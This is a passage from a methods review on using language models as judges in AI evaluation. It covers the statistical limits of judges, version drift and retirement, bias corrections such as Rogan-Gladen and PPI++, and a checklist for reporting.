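Evaluators who use a panel should not count its votes as separate observations when they test whether one model is better than another. Hossain and colleagues ran simulations with ten open-weight judges and 100 questions. In up to 28% of cases, the difference between models was statistically significant when every vote counted separately but not when each question counted once.

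Disagreement within a panel can also show where human raters are most needed. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on about a third of the MNLI items, and they were right on 91% of those. On the rest, the majority was right only 63% of the time. An evaluator who can collect only a few human labels could use most of them on the disputed items and some on the unanimous ones, since about 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

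## When graded models overtake the judge or the judge is replaced

A default judge stays the same while the models it grades keep improving, so after a year or two it may be weaker than they are. If so, its verdicts become less useful, but replacing it may make the new scores impossible to compare with the old ones.

### How much a weaker judge adds to human labels

Suppose people have graded $n$ of a model's answers, and the judge has graded those and a much larger number $N$ of others. The judge's average may be biased, but the evaluator can measure the bias on the $n$ answers that both have graded and correct for it:

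$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j - J_j)$$

$J$ is the judge's verdict and $H$ the human one, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers, and on 100 others it passes 88 while people pass 80, the estimated human pass rate is 90% − 8% = 82%. This estimate is correct on average, however biased the judge is. But the correction is noisy because it comes from only 100 answers, and a judge that is often wrong makes it noisier.

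Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much such a method can achieve. They used a version that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative, and proved that no other unbiased method does better if it treats the judge as a black box. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is worth at most

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

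labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones on this model's answers. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1/0.75 = 1.33, so 100 human labels do the work of at most 133. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 1/0.19 = 5.3, and they do the work of about 526.

The main theorem applies when the judge is no better at grading than the model is at answering. If the judge agrees with the human labels at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best double the value of the human labels.

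Counting the errors shows why such a judge helps so little. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge grades 15 of the 100 wrongly, either by missing a bad answer or by rejecting a good one. Since the judge makes more mistakes than there are bad answers, it must reject more good answers than bad ones. At best, it catches all 10 bad answers and rejects 15 good ones, which gives a correlation of 0.58 and a factor of 1.5. If it catches only 5 bad answers and rejects 10 good ones, its agreement rate is still 85%, but the factor falls to 1.12.

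Most judges in this position cannot achieve even a factor of 2. The proof implies that when a judge's agreement rate is above two thirds, the factor is at most twice that rate, or 1.6 for a judge with 80% agreement.

Without human labels, an overtaken judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. Model A gets those 80 and 5 others right, and model B gets those 80 and 15 others right. The judge marks the extra correct answers as wrong and the mistakes it shares with each model as right, so A scores 95 and B scores 85. Real models' correct answers rarely overlap this neatly with the judge's, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to MMLU, 79% of them correct, as the key for the ten leading models, the ranking changed considerably. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but made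 random errors kept the order almost intact.

### Tests of the limit

On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3 70B as the key for grading other models, so judging was exactly as hard as answering. The factor stayed below 2, often far below, except when a leading model graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-bench, they compared GPT-4's verdicts with the majority verdict of the experts. The factor came close to 2 for some of the six models but never exceeded it.

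They also let the judge give probabilities instead of firm verdicts. This helped a little, but the factor remained below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Treating each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately didn't help much either. When GPT-4 graded two stronger models, the factor was below 2 in every subject.

The theorem's condition is less common in pairwise comparison, where a model's score is its win rate. A model that wins half its contests scores 50%, and most judges agree with people more often than that. The formula still applies. For evenly matched models and a judge that errs equally often in both directions, the correlation is $2a-1$, where $a$ is the agreement rate. The judge must therefore agree with people slightly more than 85% of the time to double the value of the human labels.

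The table applies the formula to results from earlier sections. For the two sets of votes, it leaves out ties and assumes evenly matched models.

| Judge and task | Agreement rate | Graded models' score | Correlation | Each human label is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge, programming feedback | 91% | 92.5% | 0.24 | 1.06 labels |
| GPT-4.1, Search Arena votes | 68% | 50% | 0.36 | 1.15 labels |
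| GPT-4, MT-bench votes | 85% | 50% | 0.70 | 1.96 labels |
| GPT-4o, fire-safety questions | 88% | 72% | 0.76 | 2.3 labels |
| GPT-4 Turbo, TriviaQA | 94.5% | 70% | 0.87 | 4.1 labels |

The judge of programming feedback has the second-highest agreement rate but adds almost nothing, because it misses most of the few bad answers. Both judges that exceed a factor of 2 had a correct answer to compare with.

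### When the limit does not apply

The limit of 2 applies when the judge is no better at grading than the model is at answering. If the judge makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many errors as the model, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$. A judge with half as many errors could make each human label worth up to 4, and one with a tenth as many could make it worth up to 20.

A judge can reach such low error rates on a model stronger than itself if grading is much easier than answering. This is often true when the evaluator supplies a reference answer or breaks the grading into simple checks, as in the study of scientific laws. Dorner and colleagues also mention judges trained for one task on plenty of data. These aids are not available for an essay or a research plan, where a judge may need to understand the subject as well as the writer does to notice what is wrong.

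The proof also assumes that the evaluator learns the judge's error rates only from the human labels for the model being graded. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead bases its estimate partly on the rates at which the judge passes good and bad answers. If earlier work has set reliable bounds on these rates, fewer new labels may be enough. But a judge's error rates can differ between graded models, as they did on TriviaQA, so bounds from older models may be wrong for newer ones.

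A judge can still be useful at the frontier, since halving the number of expert labels could save thousands of dollars. But an evaluator who needs 1,000 human labels to measure a new model precisely will usually still need at least 500, even if the judge was chosen for its high agreement with people on older models.

### Upgrading the judge

Switching to a newer or larger judge does not always help. In their audit, Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. They also included GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro for reference. The table shows how often the judges matched the human labels on four datasets.

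| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (misleading answer pairs) | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (general instructions) | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

No judge was best on every dataset, and on two of them the largest Qwen3 model did no better than the smallest. Yang and colleagues ran 18 tests comparing judges of neighbouring sizes or releases on the three pairwise datasets. Only two differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Both were between Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, on the Chatbot Arena votes and on LLMBar, where accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% with the larger model.

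Each MiniMax release scored within 2.2 points of the one before it on all three of these datasets. The newest, M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the two answers were swapped. On PandaLM, the best judge's kappa was 0.75, compared with 0.92 for human raters, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the small differences between MiniMax releases there.

These results cover only two model families, and a larger jump between generations might bring a clear gain. But they show that an evaluator cannot assume the next release will be a better judge. Having the same accuracy also does not make two judges interchangeable. If each is right on 75% of pairs but they err on different pairs, they disagree on half of all pairs.

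### Why scores from two versions are not comparable

Suppose a model scored 7.2 with last year's judge, and a newer model scores 7.5 with this year's. The newer model seems better, but if the new judge gives every answer half a point more, it is 0.2 points worse. The evaluator could correct for a uniform change like this by subtracting the half point, but often the change is less regular.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested three judge replacements, each within one model family. The old and new versions scored the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. The table gives the results for 220 proposals (300 for Mistral), with shifts expressed in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

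| Change of judge | Average shift | Kendall's tau between the two rankings | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Some of these changes would have happened without a new version, because a judge's scores vary between runs. But the share of the top 30% that changed was 12, 35 and 14 percentage points higher with the new versions than with reruns of the same version.

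Gemma's average shift was small, but Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on those they had rated highest. Adding the same amount to every score cannot correct both changes. Any conversion from old scores to new ones also has to treat proposals with the same old score identically, even if the new judge scores one much higher than another. For both Qwen and Gemma, a linear conversion fitted to all 220 proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual scores changed.

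Mistral Small 3.2 had a worse problem, giving 93% of the proposals the same score even though its written comments were specific to each one. An evaluator who looked only at the average score would have concluded that the judge was more lenient and missed that its scores barely distinguished between proposals. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the model did not have this problem with code reviews.

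The gap persisted for Qwen and Gemma when both versions received identical background facts about each proposal, so it was not simply due to the new versions being better informed. The direction of the change was also unpredictable. Scores became 0.73 SD stricter when Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as the judge, but DeepSeek's "pro" model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its "flash" model on a smaller set of 48 proposals.

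### Judges that change or disappear

An evaluator may not know that the judge has changed. On June 27, 2023, OpenAI automatically switched users of its GPT-4 API from the March version, GPT-4-0314, to the June version, GPT-4-0613. Any grading script that specified only "gpt-4" would have switched judges that week.

Chiang and colleagues later separated the Chatbot Arena votes for the two versions. The older one had a rating of 1201 and the newer one 1152, so users would prefer the older one in about 57% of contests. They warned that the site's users or the competing models might have changed over the same period, so they put the older version back online, and it still did well in 1,000 new votes. These ratings measure the two versions as chatbots, not as judges, but they make it unlikely that both would have graded identically.

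A judge's retirement is easier to notice than its being overtaken, but harder to work around. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down GPT-4-0314 and GPT-4-1106-preview, the first GPT-4 Turbo model, on March 26, 2026. Losing GPT-4-0314, Arena-Hard's original baseline, does little harm because evaluators can keep using its saved answers, but a retired judge cannot grade anything new. Tatsu Lab's *alpaca eval* page lists a GPT-4 Turbo judge as the default for AlpacaEval 2.0, and EvalScope's *alpaca eval* page, which describes another implementation of the benchmark, lists GPT-4-1106-preview. Anyone who now adds a model to a ranking made with GPT-4-1106-preview has to use a different judge.

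An earlier case is TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. It originally relied on judges that its creators had trained from OpenAI's Curie model. After OpenAI took Curie offline, other researchers trained new judges from the open model Llama 2 7B.

Replacements may not last long either. OpenAI recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 in place of the models it shut down in March 2026. By November, it had scheduled GPT-5 to shut down on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. An evaluator who followed the advice would therefore need a third judge within ten months. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three months. Models with "preview" in their name may get as little as two weeks.

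### Keeping scores comparable

The first precaution is to name an exact version in the grading script, such as "gpt-4-0613" instead of "gpt-4". This prevents automatic switches like the one in June 2023, but the provider can still retire that version. The evaluator should keep the grading prompt in the same script, because changing the prompt can affect scores more than changing the model. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash moved average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, while telling the original judge to be stricter moved them by up to 0.23.

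Li proposes detecting silent changes by regrading a fixed set of human-labelled answers at regular intervals. The answers and labels stay the same, so any change in the gap between the judge's grades and the human labels must come from the judge. With 200 such answers, and one regraded for every five ordinary items, the method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 simulated runs on chat answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 answers, and one regraded for every 20 items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs for each type.

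Li's method uses a test that stays valid however often the evaluator checks for a change. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score is a poor substitute because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. On chat answers, this approach raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which the judge had not changed.

When a replacement is unavoidable, the best solution is to regrade all the old outputs with the new judge. The evaluator must have saved those outputs but doesn't have to run the old models again. Arena-Hard's verdicts cost about $20 per model in 2024, so regrading 20 models would have cost about $400. The evaluator should also grade some new outputs with the old judge before that judge is shut down. If both judges rank the models the same way, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the change of judge. If they disagree, the evaluator needs human labels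 to find out which is right.

If regrading everything is too expensive, Zhang and Yang suggest testing the new judge with about 200 calls on a small set of items, some known to be good and some known to be flawed. The evaluator should reject the new judge if it gives more than half the items the same score or barely separates the good from the flawed. If its ranking differs from the old judge's by more than either judge's ranking varies between runs, the evaluator should regrade everything or keep the old judge. If the new judge's scores are only higher or lower overall, converting them may be enough.

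Zhang and Yang settled on these thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the check needs more testing. For the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, it indicated that conversion was appropriate. Conversion reduced the share of proposals that passed under one version but not the other from 33% to 19%. A 19% disagreement rate may be acceptable for tracking an average, but not for deciding which individual answers pass.

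Evaluators who use an open-weight judge can avoid forced replacement by saving the weights and running the same model for as long as their hardware and software allow. But a frozen judge will eventually be weaker than the models it grades, and the doubling limit will then apply. Evaluators running a long-term benchmark could therefore use a frozen open-weight judge to track progress over the years and a newer judge to compare the current leaders. If both judges grade every new model, evaluators can see when the rankings start to differ and collect human labels for the models on which the judges disagree.

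## Checking, correcting and reporting the choice of judge

This invented sentence is typical of how a methods section might justify its judge: "We use model X as judge because it aligns best with human raters; other judges gave uniformly high scores." A reader cannot tell from it who the human raters were, what they graded or how many answers they labelled. "Aligns best" could refer to old chatbot votes or to three lawyers who graded answers from the same study. The sentence doesn't name the other judges or give their scores, so "uniformly high" might mean that they were lenient or that most of the answers were good. It also leaves out when the authors chose model X, and they could have written it after grading everything with five judges and keeping the one whose results they liked.

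### Labelling a sample

To check a judge, an evaluator needs human labels on answers from the task and models under study, including enough bad answers. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction, the judge assessed whether each response contained a faithful description. It agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses, but only because it passed all 105, including the three they had found inaccurate. Three bad answers are too few to measure specificity, the share of bad answers a judge catches. A judge that normally catches 60% of bad answers would miss all three about 6% of the time. With 50 bad answers, a specificity of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points, and with 200 the margin is about 6.

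If only one answer in ten is bad, finding 50 bad ones by random sampling takes about 500 labels. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, used a less labour-intensive method. Two judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, graded the same 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252, along with 252 of the responses on which the judges agreed. The calculations counted each labelled agreement as about 11 responses, so that the disputed cases did not count for more than their real share.

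The human raters should not see the judge's verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the verdict, which, according to the paper, biases the human labels towards the judge's. Having at least three people label each answer shows how often people agree with each other.

### Comparing the candidates

Every candidate judge should grade the same answers with the same prompt and references. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* recommends that the evaluator check for missing, off-scale or constant scores before comparing them. In that project's test of a coach for dental hygiene students, the checks also showed that some graded answers had been cut off.

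The evaluator can then compare each judge's score distribution with the human one, and calculate chance-corrected agreement, sensitivity and specificity. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, had three judges grade the same 200 answers. Its main judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with the human rater on 96.5% of them (95% interval 92.9% to 98.6%), with a kappa of 0.93. In the seven disagreements, GPT-5-mini was too strict six times and too lenient once. The study's main weakness is that one person provided all the human labels.

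When two judges grade the same answers, only the answers on which they disagree show which is better. If they disagree on 20 of 200, one of them has to be right on at least 15 of the 20 for the difference to be statistically significant. Often neither judge will reach this threshold, and the evaluator can then choose by cost or by which errors do less harm. In the finance study, DeepSeek agreed with the human labels on 91.4% of responses and Claude on 90.0%. The two judges disagreed on 252 responses, and the human rater sided with DeepSeek on about three in five of these, which is unlikely to be chance. The researchers also preferred DeepSeek because it tended to reject acceptable answers, whereas Claude tended to accept bad ones. They did not want to overstate how well their models had recovered after compression.

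The best judge overall may still miss the errors that matter most for a particular task. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on answers with different kinds of planted errors. On 245 difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 89.7% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 80.5%. But when the flawed answer left out an important qualification, Sonnet was right only 59.2% of the time and Haiku 70.5%. An evaluator of medical or legal advice should therefore include answers with such omissions in the labelled sample.

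Norman and colleagues recommend testing judges on at least two datasets with different kinds of labels, because some of the 21 judges they compared shifted in rank by as many as 14 places between datasets. They also advise measuring consistency and bias together, since two judges in commercial use scored above 0.95 for consistency between runs but had a severe position bias.

### Choosing the best of many judges

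The more judges an evaluator tries, the more likely it is that the winner was partly lucky. Suppose ten judges would all agree with people on 80% of answers in the long run. On a sample of 100 answers, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average, if their errors are independent. The expected inflation is roughly

$$d_k\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)(1-r)}{n}}$$

where $a$ is the true agreement rate, $n$ the number of labelled answers and $r$ the correlation between the judges' errors. The factor $d_k$ depends on the number of candidates, and is 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. With an error correlation of 0.4, which is typical of frontier judges, the winner would still score about 85%. Each combination of model and prompt counts as a candidate, so five models with four prompts each make twenty. If some of the judges really are better than others, the inflation is usually smaller,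 but it rarely disappears.

The remedy is to choose the judge using one part of the labels and report its agreement on the rest. In the example, the chosen judge's agreement on the second part would average 80%, its true rate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from countries including the UK and the US, gives similar advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for any part of an evaluation that evaluators adjust as they go. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for adjustments and the rest for final results, but adds that the number of items in each part matters more than the percentages. With 200 labels, holding out a quarter would leave only 50 for measuring the judge's agreement, so an even split is probably better.

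Splitting the labels doesn't help if the evaluator picks a judge after seeing which models it favours. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains why the usual safeguard, registering the analysis in advance, is weak here. Registration works when the data don't exist yet, but anyone can run an available LLM as often as they like before registering. The paper proposes committing to an analysis that will use a model not yet released.

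Grading everything with the runner-up as well is easier. The finance researchers did this with Claude, and their conclusions did not change. Nagl and colleagues also tried different judges on their German law exams. Stricter judges passed fewer solutions at the fixed 50-point pass mark, but every judge ranked the systems in the same order. Adjusting each judge's scores by its average difference from the human reviewers largely restored the pass rates.

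### Correcting a pass rate

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$ can rearrange the pass-rate formula to recover the true share of good answers, $t$, from the reported pass rate, $p$:

$$t = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

The lenient judge, with $s = 0.95$ and $c = 0.30$, passed 85% of a model's answers when 60% were good. The correction gives $(0.85 + 0.30 - 1)/(0.95 + 0.30 - 1) = 0.15/0.25 = 60\%$.

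Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges, together with a confidence interval that allows for errors in $s$ and $c$.

Small errors in $s$ and $c$ can matter a lot. If the evaluator had measured the specificity as 35% instead of 30%, the corrected pass rate would be 67%, and with a measured specificity of 25% it would be 50%. The formula divides by $s+c-1$, which is only 0.25 here, so it magnifies every error in the numerator. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the standard error $\text{SE}$ of the corrected rate follows from

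$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-t)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + t^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good answers with human labels. With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labels of each kind, the standard error is about 10 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 80%. More judge verdicts barely help because, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, they reduce only the first term. Even with unlimited verdicts, the interval would run from about 42% to 78%.

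If people had instead graded 200 random answers from the model and ignored the judge, the margin would have been about 7 points. Lee and colleagues calculated how good a judge must be for their correction to do better than human grading alone. For a model that wins half its comparisons, a judge that errs equally in both directions has to be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

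Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but it is an unusually easy case. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and it passes 30% of the answers, which is what it would pass if every answer were bad. The corrected rate is therefore 0, and the interval is cut off there. If the same judge passed 70% of the answers, the formula would require about 540 labels, compared with about 340 for human grading alone.

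With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible results. On one dataset, the study of LLM recommenders had only three bad answers for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled items for each of two conditions. The interval for the corrected difference between the conditions ran from −15 to +20 points, which was too wide to show which condition was better.

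### Using the labels more efficiently

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, challenged the choice of correction. They proved that prediction-powered inference, the earlier method of subtracting the judge's average error, gives more precise estimates in large samples. The version that gives a less informative judge less weight is PPI++:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{H} + \lambda\,(\bar{J}_{\text{all}} - \bar{J}_{\text{labelled}})$$

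$\bar{H}$ is the human pass rate on the labelled answers, the two $\bar{J}$ terms are the judge's pass rates on the large set and on the labelled answers, and $\lambda$ is the judge's weight.

The table compares the methods for a model that gives good answers 60% of the time, assuming 200 human labels on randomly chosen answers and unlimited judge verdicts. It shows the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for the lenient judge and for a judge with GPT-4 Turbo's error rates on TriviaQA.

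| Method | Lenient judge (s = 95%, c = 30%) | Better judge (s = 96%, c = 91%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 18.6 | 3.8 |
| Subtracting the average error | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| PPI++ | 6.4 | 3.3 |

With the better judge, all three corrections roughly halve the margin of error. With the lenient judge, the first correction is much worse than not using the judge at all, and PPI++ is only slightly better than using the human labels alone.

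Lee and colleagues defend their method on different grounds, because its correction with sensitivity and specificity doesn't depend on the share of good answers in the labelled sample. Suppose the evaluator deliberately collects equal numbers of good and bad answers for that sample. The lenient judge passes 82.5% of them, 32.5 points too many. Subtracting 32.5 points from the 85% it reports for the tested model gives 52.5% instead of the correct 60%. The correction with sensitivity and specificity still gives 60%. An evaluator who adds extra bad answers should use this correction or, if the sampling rates are known, weight the labels as the finance researchers did.

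### When a correction makes a comparison worse

The defence by Lee and colleagues assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled answers as on the tested model's. If this held for every model, $s$ and $c$ could be measured once and reused. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) showed that reusing them can give badly wrong results. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose correct answers are known. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

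| Method | Biology | Math |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Same $s$ and $c$ for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Separate $s$ and $c$ for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

Gemma was slightly better at biology, but the judge ranked it well below Qwen, and the shared correction more than doubled the mistake. Some algebra explains why. If both models have the same $s$ and $c$, the corrected difference is

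$$t_A - t_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{s + c - 1}$$

If a judge is better than chance, a shared correction widens the gap between scores without changing their order, so it cannot fix a wrong ranking.

In biology, $s+c-1$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's good answers from bad ones. Fiedler recommends measuring this figure for each model and reporting the difference between models with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero, as it did in biology, is a clear warning. But in math the interval included zero, and the shared correction still gave a confident but wrong result. Even PPI++ overestimated Gemma's lead in biology. When a judge is this poor, the evaluator should make a weaker claim rather than look for a better formula.

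Human labels for each model or condition can correct a judge's bias that affects some of them more than others. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests whether a "plain writing" mode improves a chatbot. The judge prefers long answers, and plain writing makes them shorter, so the raw scores show no benefit. The student labels 15 random answers from each condition without knowing which condition each came from, and the corrected result shows that the mode helps. With real data, 30 labels may not give such a clear result, but the example shows why the labels have to come from both conditions.

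In a study of programming feedback, Jain and colleagues used a small set of human labels to fit a regression that models each judge's bias. This reduced the largest error in estimating the share of a model's feedback that was valid to 1.2 percentage points, half the largest error from the best combination of their 14 judges.

Publishing the raw and corrected results together helps readers see whether the correction changes the conclusions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports both, and its conclusions are the same either way. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Correcting for the judge's errors barely changes a raw match rate of 20%, but it reduces a raw rate of 5% to about 2%, because most of the matches the judge finds at that level are false.

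The opposite problem arises when a judge looks for rare failures and misses most of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, illustrates this. If a judge catches only a fifth of failures and raises no false alarms, a reported failure rate of 10% means a true rate of 50%. If it reports almost no failures and nobody has measured what share it catches, the true rate could be almost anything.

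### Published advice on reporting

The audit by Yang and colleagues in July 2026 ends with a list of what a report should contain. They ask for the number of valid items, the share of judge replies that the software could read, and how the study handled unreadable replies and ties. They also want tests of position and length bias, the correlation between judges' errors in any panel, and significance tests that account for multiple comparisons.

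The item about unreadable replies comes from a fault in their own work. In one experiment, two judges debated each verdict, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first round and the last. But the software counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A and kept no record of how many there were. Some of the apparent gain could have come from replies that became readable later. Their list covers such details well but omits who the human raters were and how many judges the evaluator tried. Fiedler's seven-point checklist covers the statistics instead, including the correction, the source of the labels, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals.

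The research institute RAND gives more advice on building a judge than on reporting one. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues tested five ways of prompting a judge on essays, biology tasks and attempts to get harmful answers from models. Using a single rubric worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline judges. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did worse, as did automatic prompt optimization, which often overfitted the synthetic tuning data. In some cases, the best judge matched or beat non-expert graders, but that comparison was a small pilot. Dev and colleagues still advise checking any judge against experts in the field before using it.

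Government guidance is more general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of its guidelines for automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft includes a section on analysing and reporting results, and the comment period ended on March 31. The international network's July guidance builds on that draft. It tells evaluators to validate LLM judges on a representative human-graded sample, to consider using several judges and prediction-powered inference, and to keep the judge's logs, model version, provider and prompts. It sets no minimum number of labels or required level of agreement.

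The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* recommends testing a judge on the specific task and estimating its biases in the same analysis as the main result. The method, which Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe in detail, is a type of regression. A simple version for two models, A and B, is

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L + \beta_2 B + \beta_3 LB$$

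where $L$ is 1 if an LLM gave the score and 0 if a person did, and $B$ is 1 for answers from model B and 0 for those from model A. Here $\beta_1$ measures how much more generous the judge is than people on model A's answers, and $\beta_2$ is the difference between the models according to people. Any extra generosity towards model B appears in $\beta_3$, which is the bias that can change the ranking. The method gives a range of plausible values for each effect, so a small human sample produces visibly uncertain results.

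### What to report

Together, these sources and the problems above suggest that an evaluation with an LLM judge should report:

- the judge's exact version, provider and settings, and the full grading prompt, including any reference answers and the rules for ties
- who the human raters were, what instructions they had, whether they saw the judge's verdicts, and how often they agreed with each other
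- how many answers they labelled, how the evaluator selected them, which models wrote them and how many were bad
- every judge and prompt tried, with the distribution of their scores next to the human one
- chance-corrected agreement, sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, from labels that played no part in choosing the judge
- sensitivity and specificity for each tested model separately, as far as the number of labels allows
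- the rule for choosing the judge, and whether the evaluator had already seen the models' results
- raw and corrected scores, with the method of correction
- whether the main conclusion holds with a second judge
- how many judge replies the software could not read, and what it did with them.

A short statement in the methods section can cover the most important items and leave the rest to an appendix. With invented figures, the opening sentence might become:

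> We graded all answers with model X (August 2026 version; prompt and settings in the appendix). Before seeing any results, we drew 400 answers at random, 200 from each of the two models we compare. Three tax advisers labelled every answer as acceptable or not, without seeing which model wrote it or any judge's verdict, and we used the majority label. We used half of these answers to choose the judge with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity from X, Y and Z, and report results on the other half. On that half, the advisers passed 60% of answers, X 65%, Y 76% and Z 81%. X accepted 95% of the 120 good answers and rejected 80% of the 80 bad ones (95% interval 70% to 87%), with a kappa of 0.77. Y rejected only 55% of the bad answers and Z only 45%. We give raw pass rates and rates corrected separately for each model. Y ranks the two models in the same order as X.

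Authors who have checked their judge less thoroughly can still report it accurately if they limit their claims: "We use model X because it is the benchmark's default judge. One of us graded 100 answers and found 15 of them bad. Model X agreed with those grades on 88 of the 100 answers and rejected 9 of the 15 bad ones. We did not test other judges."
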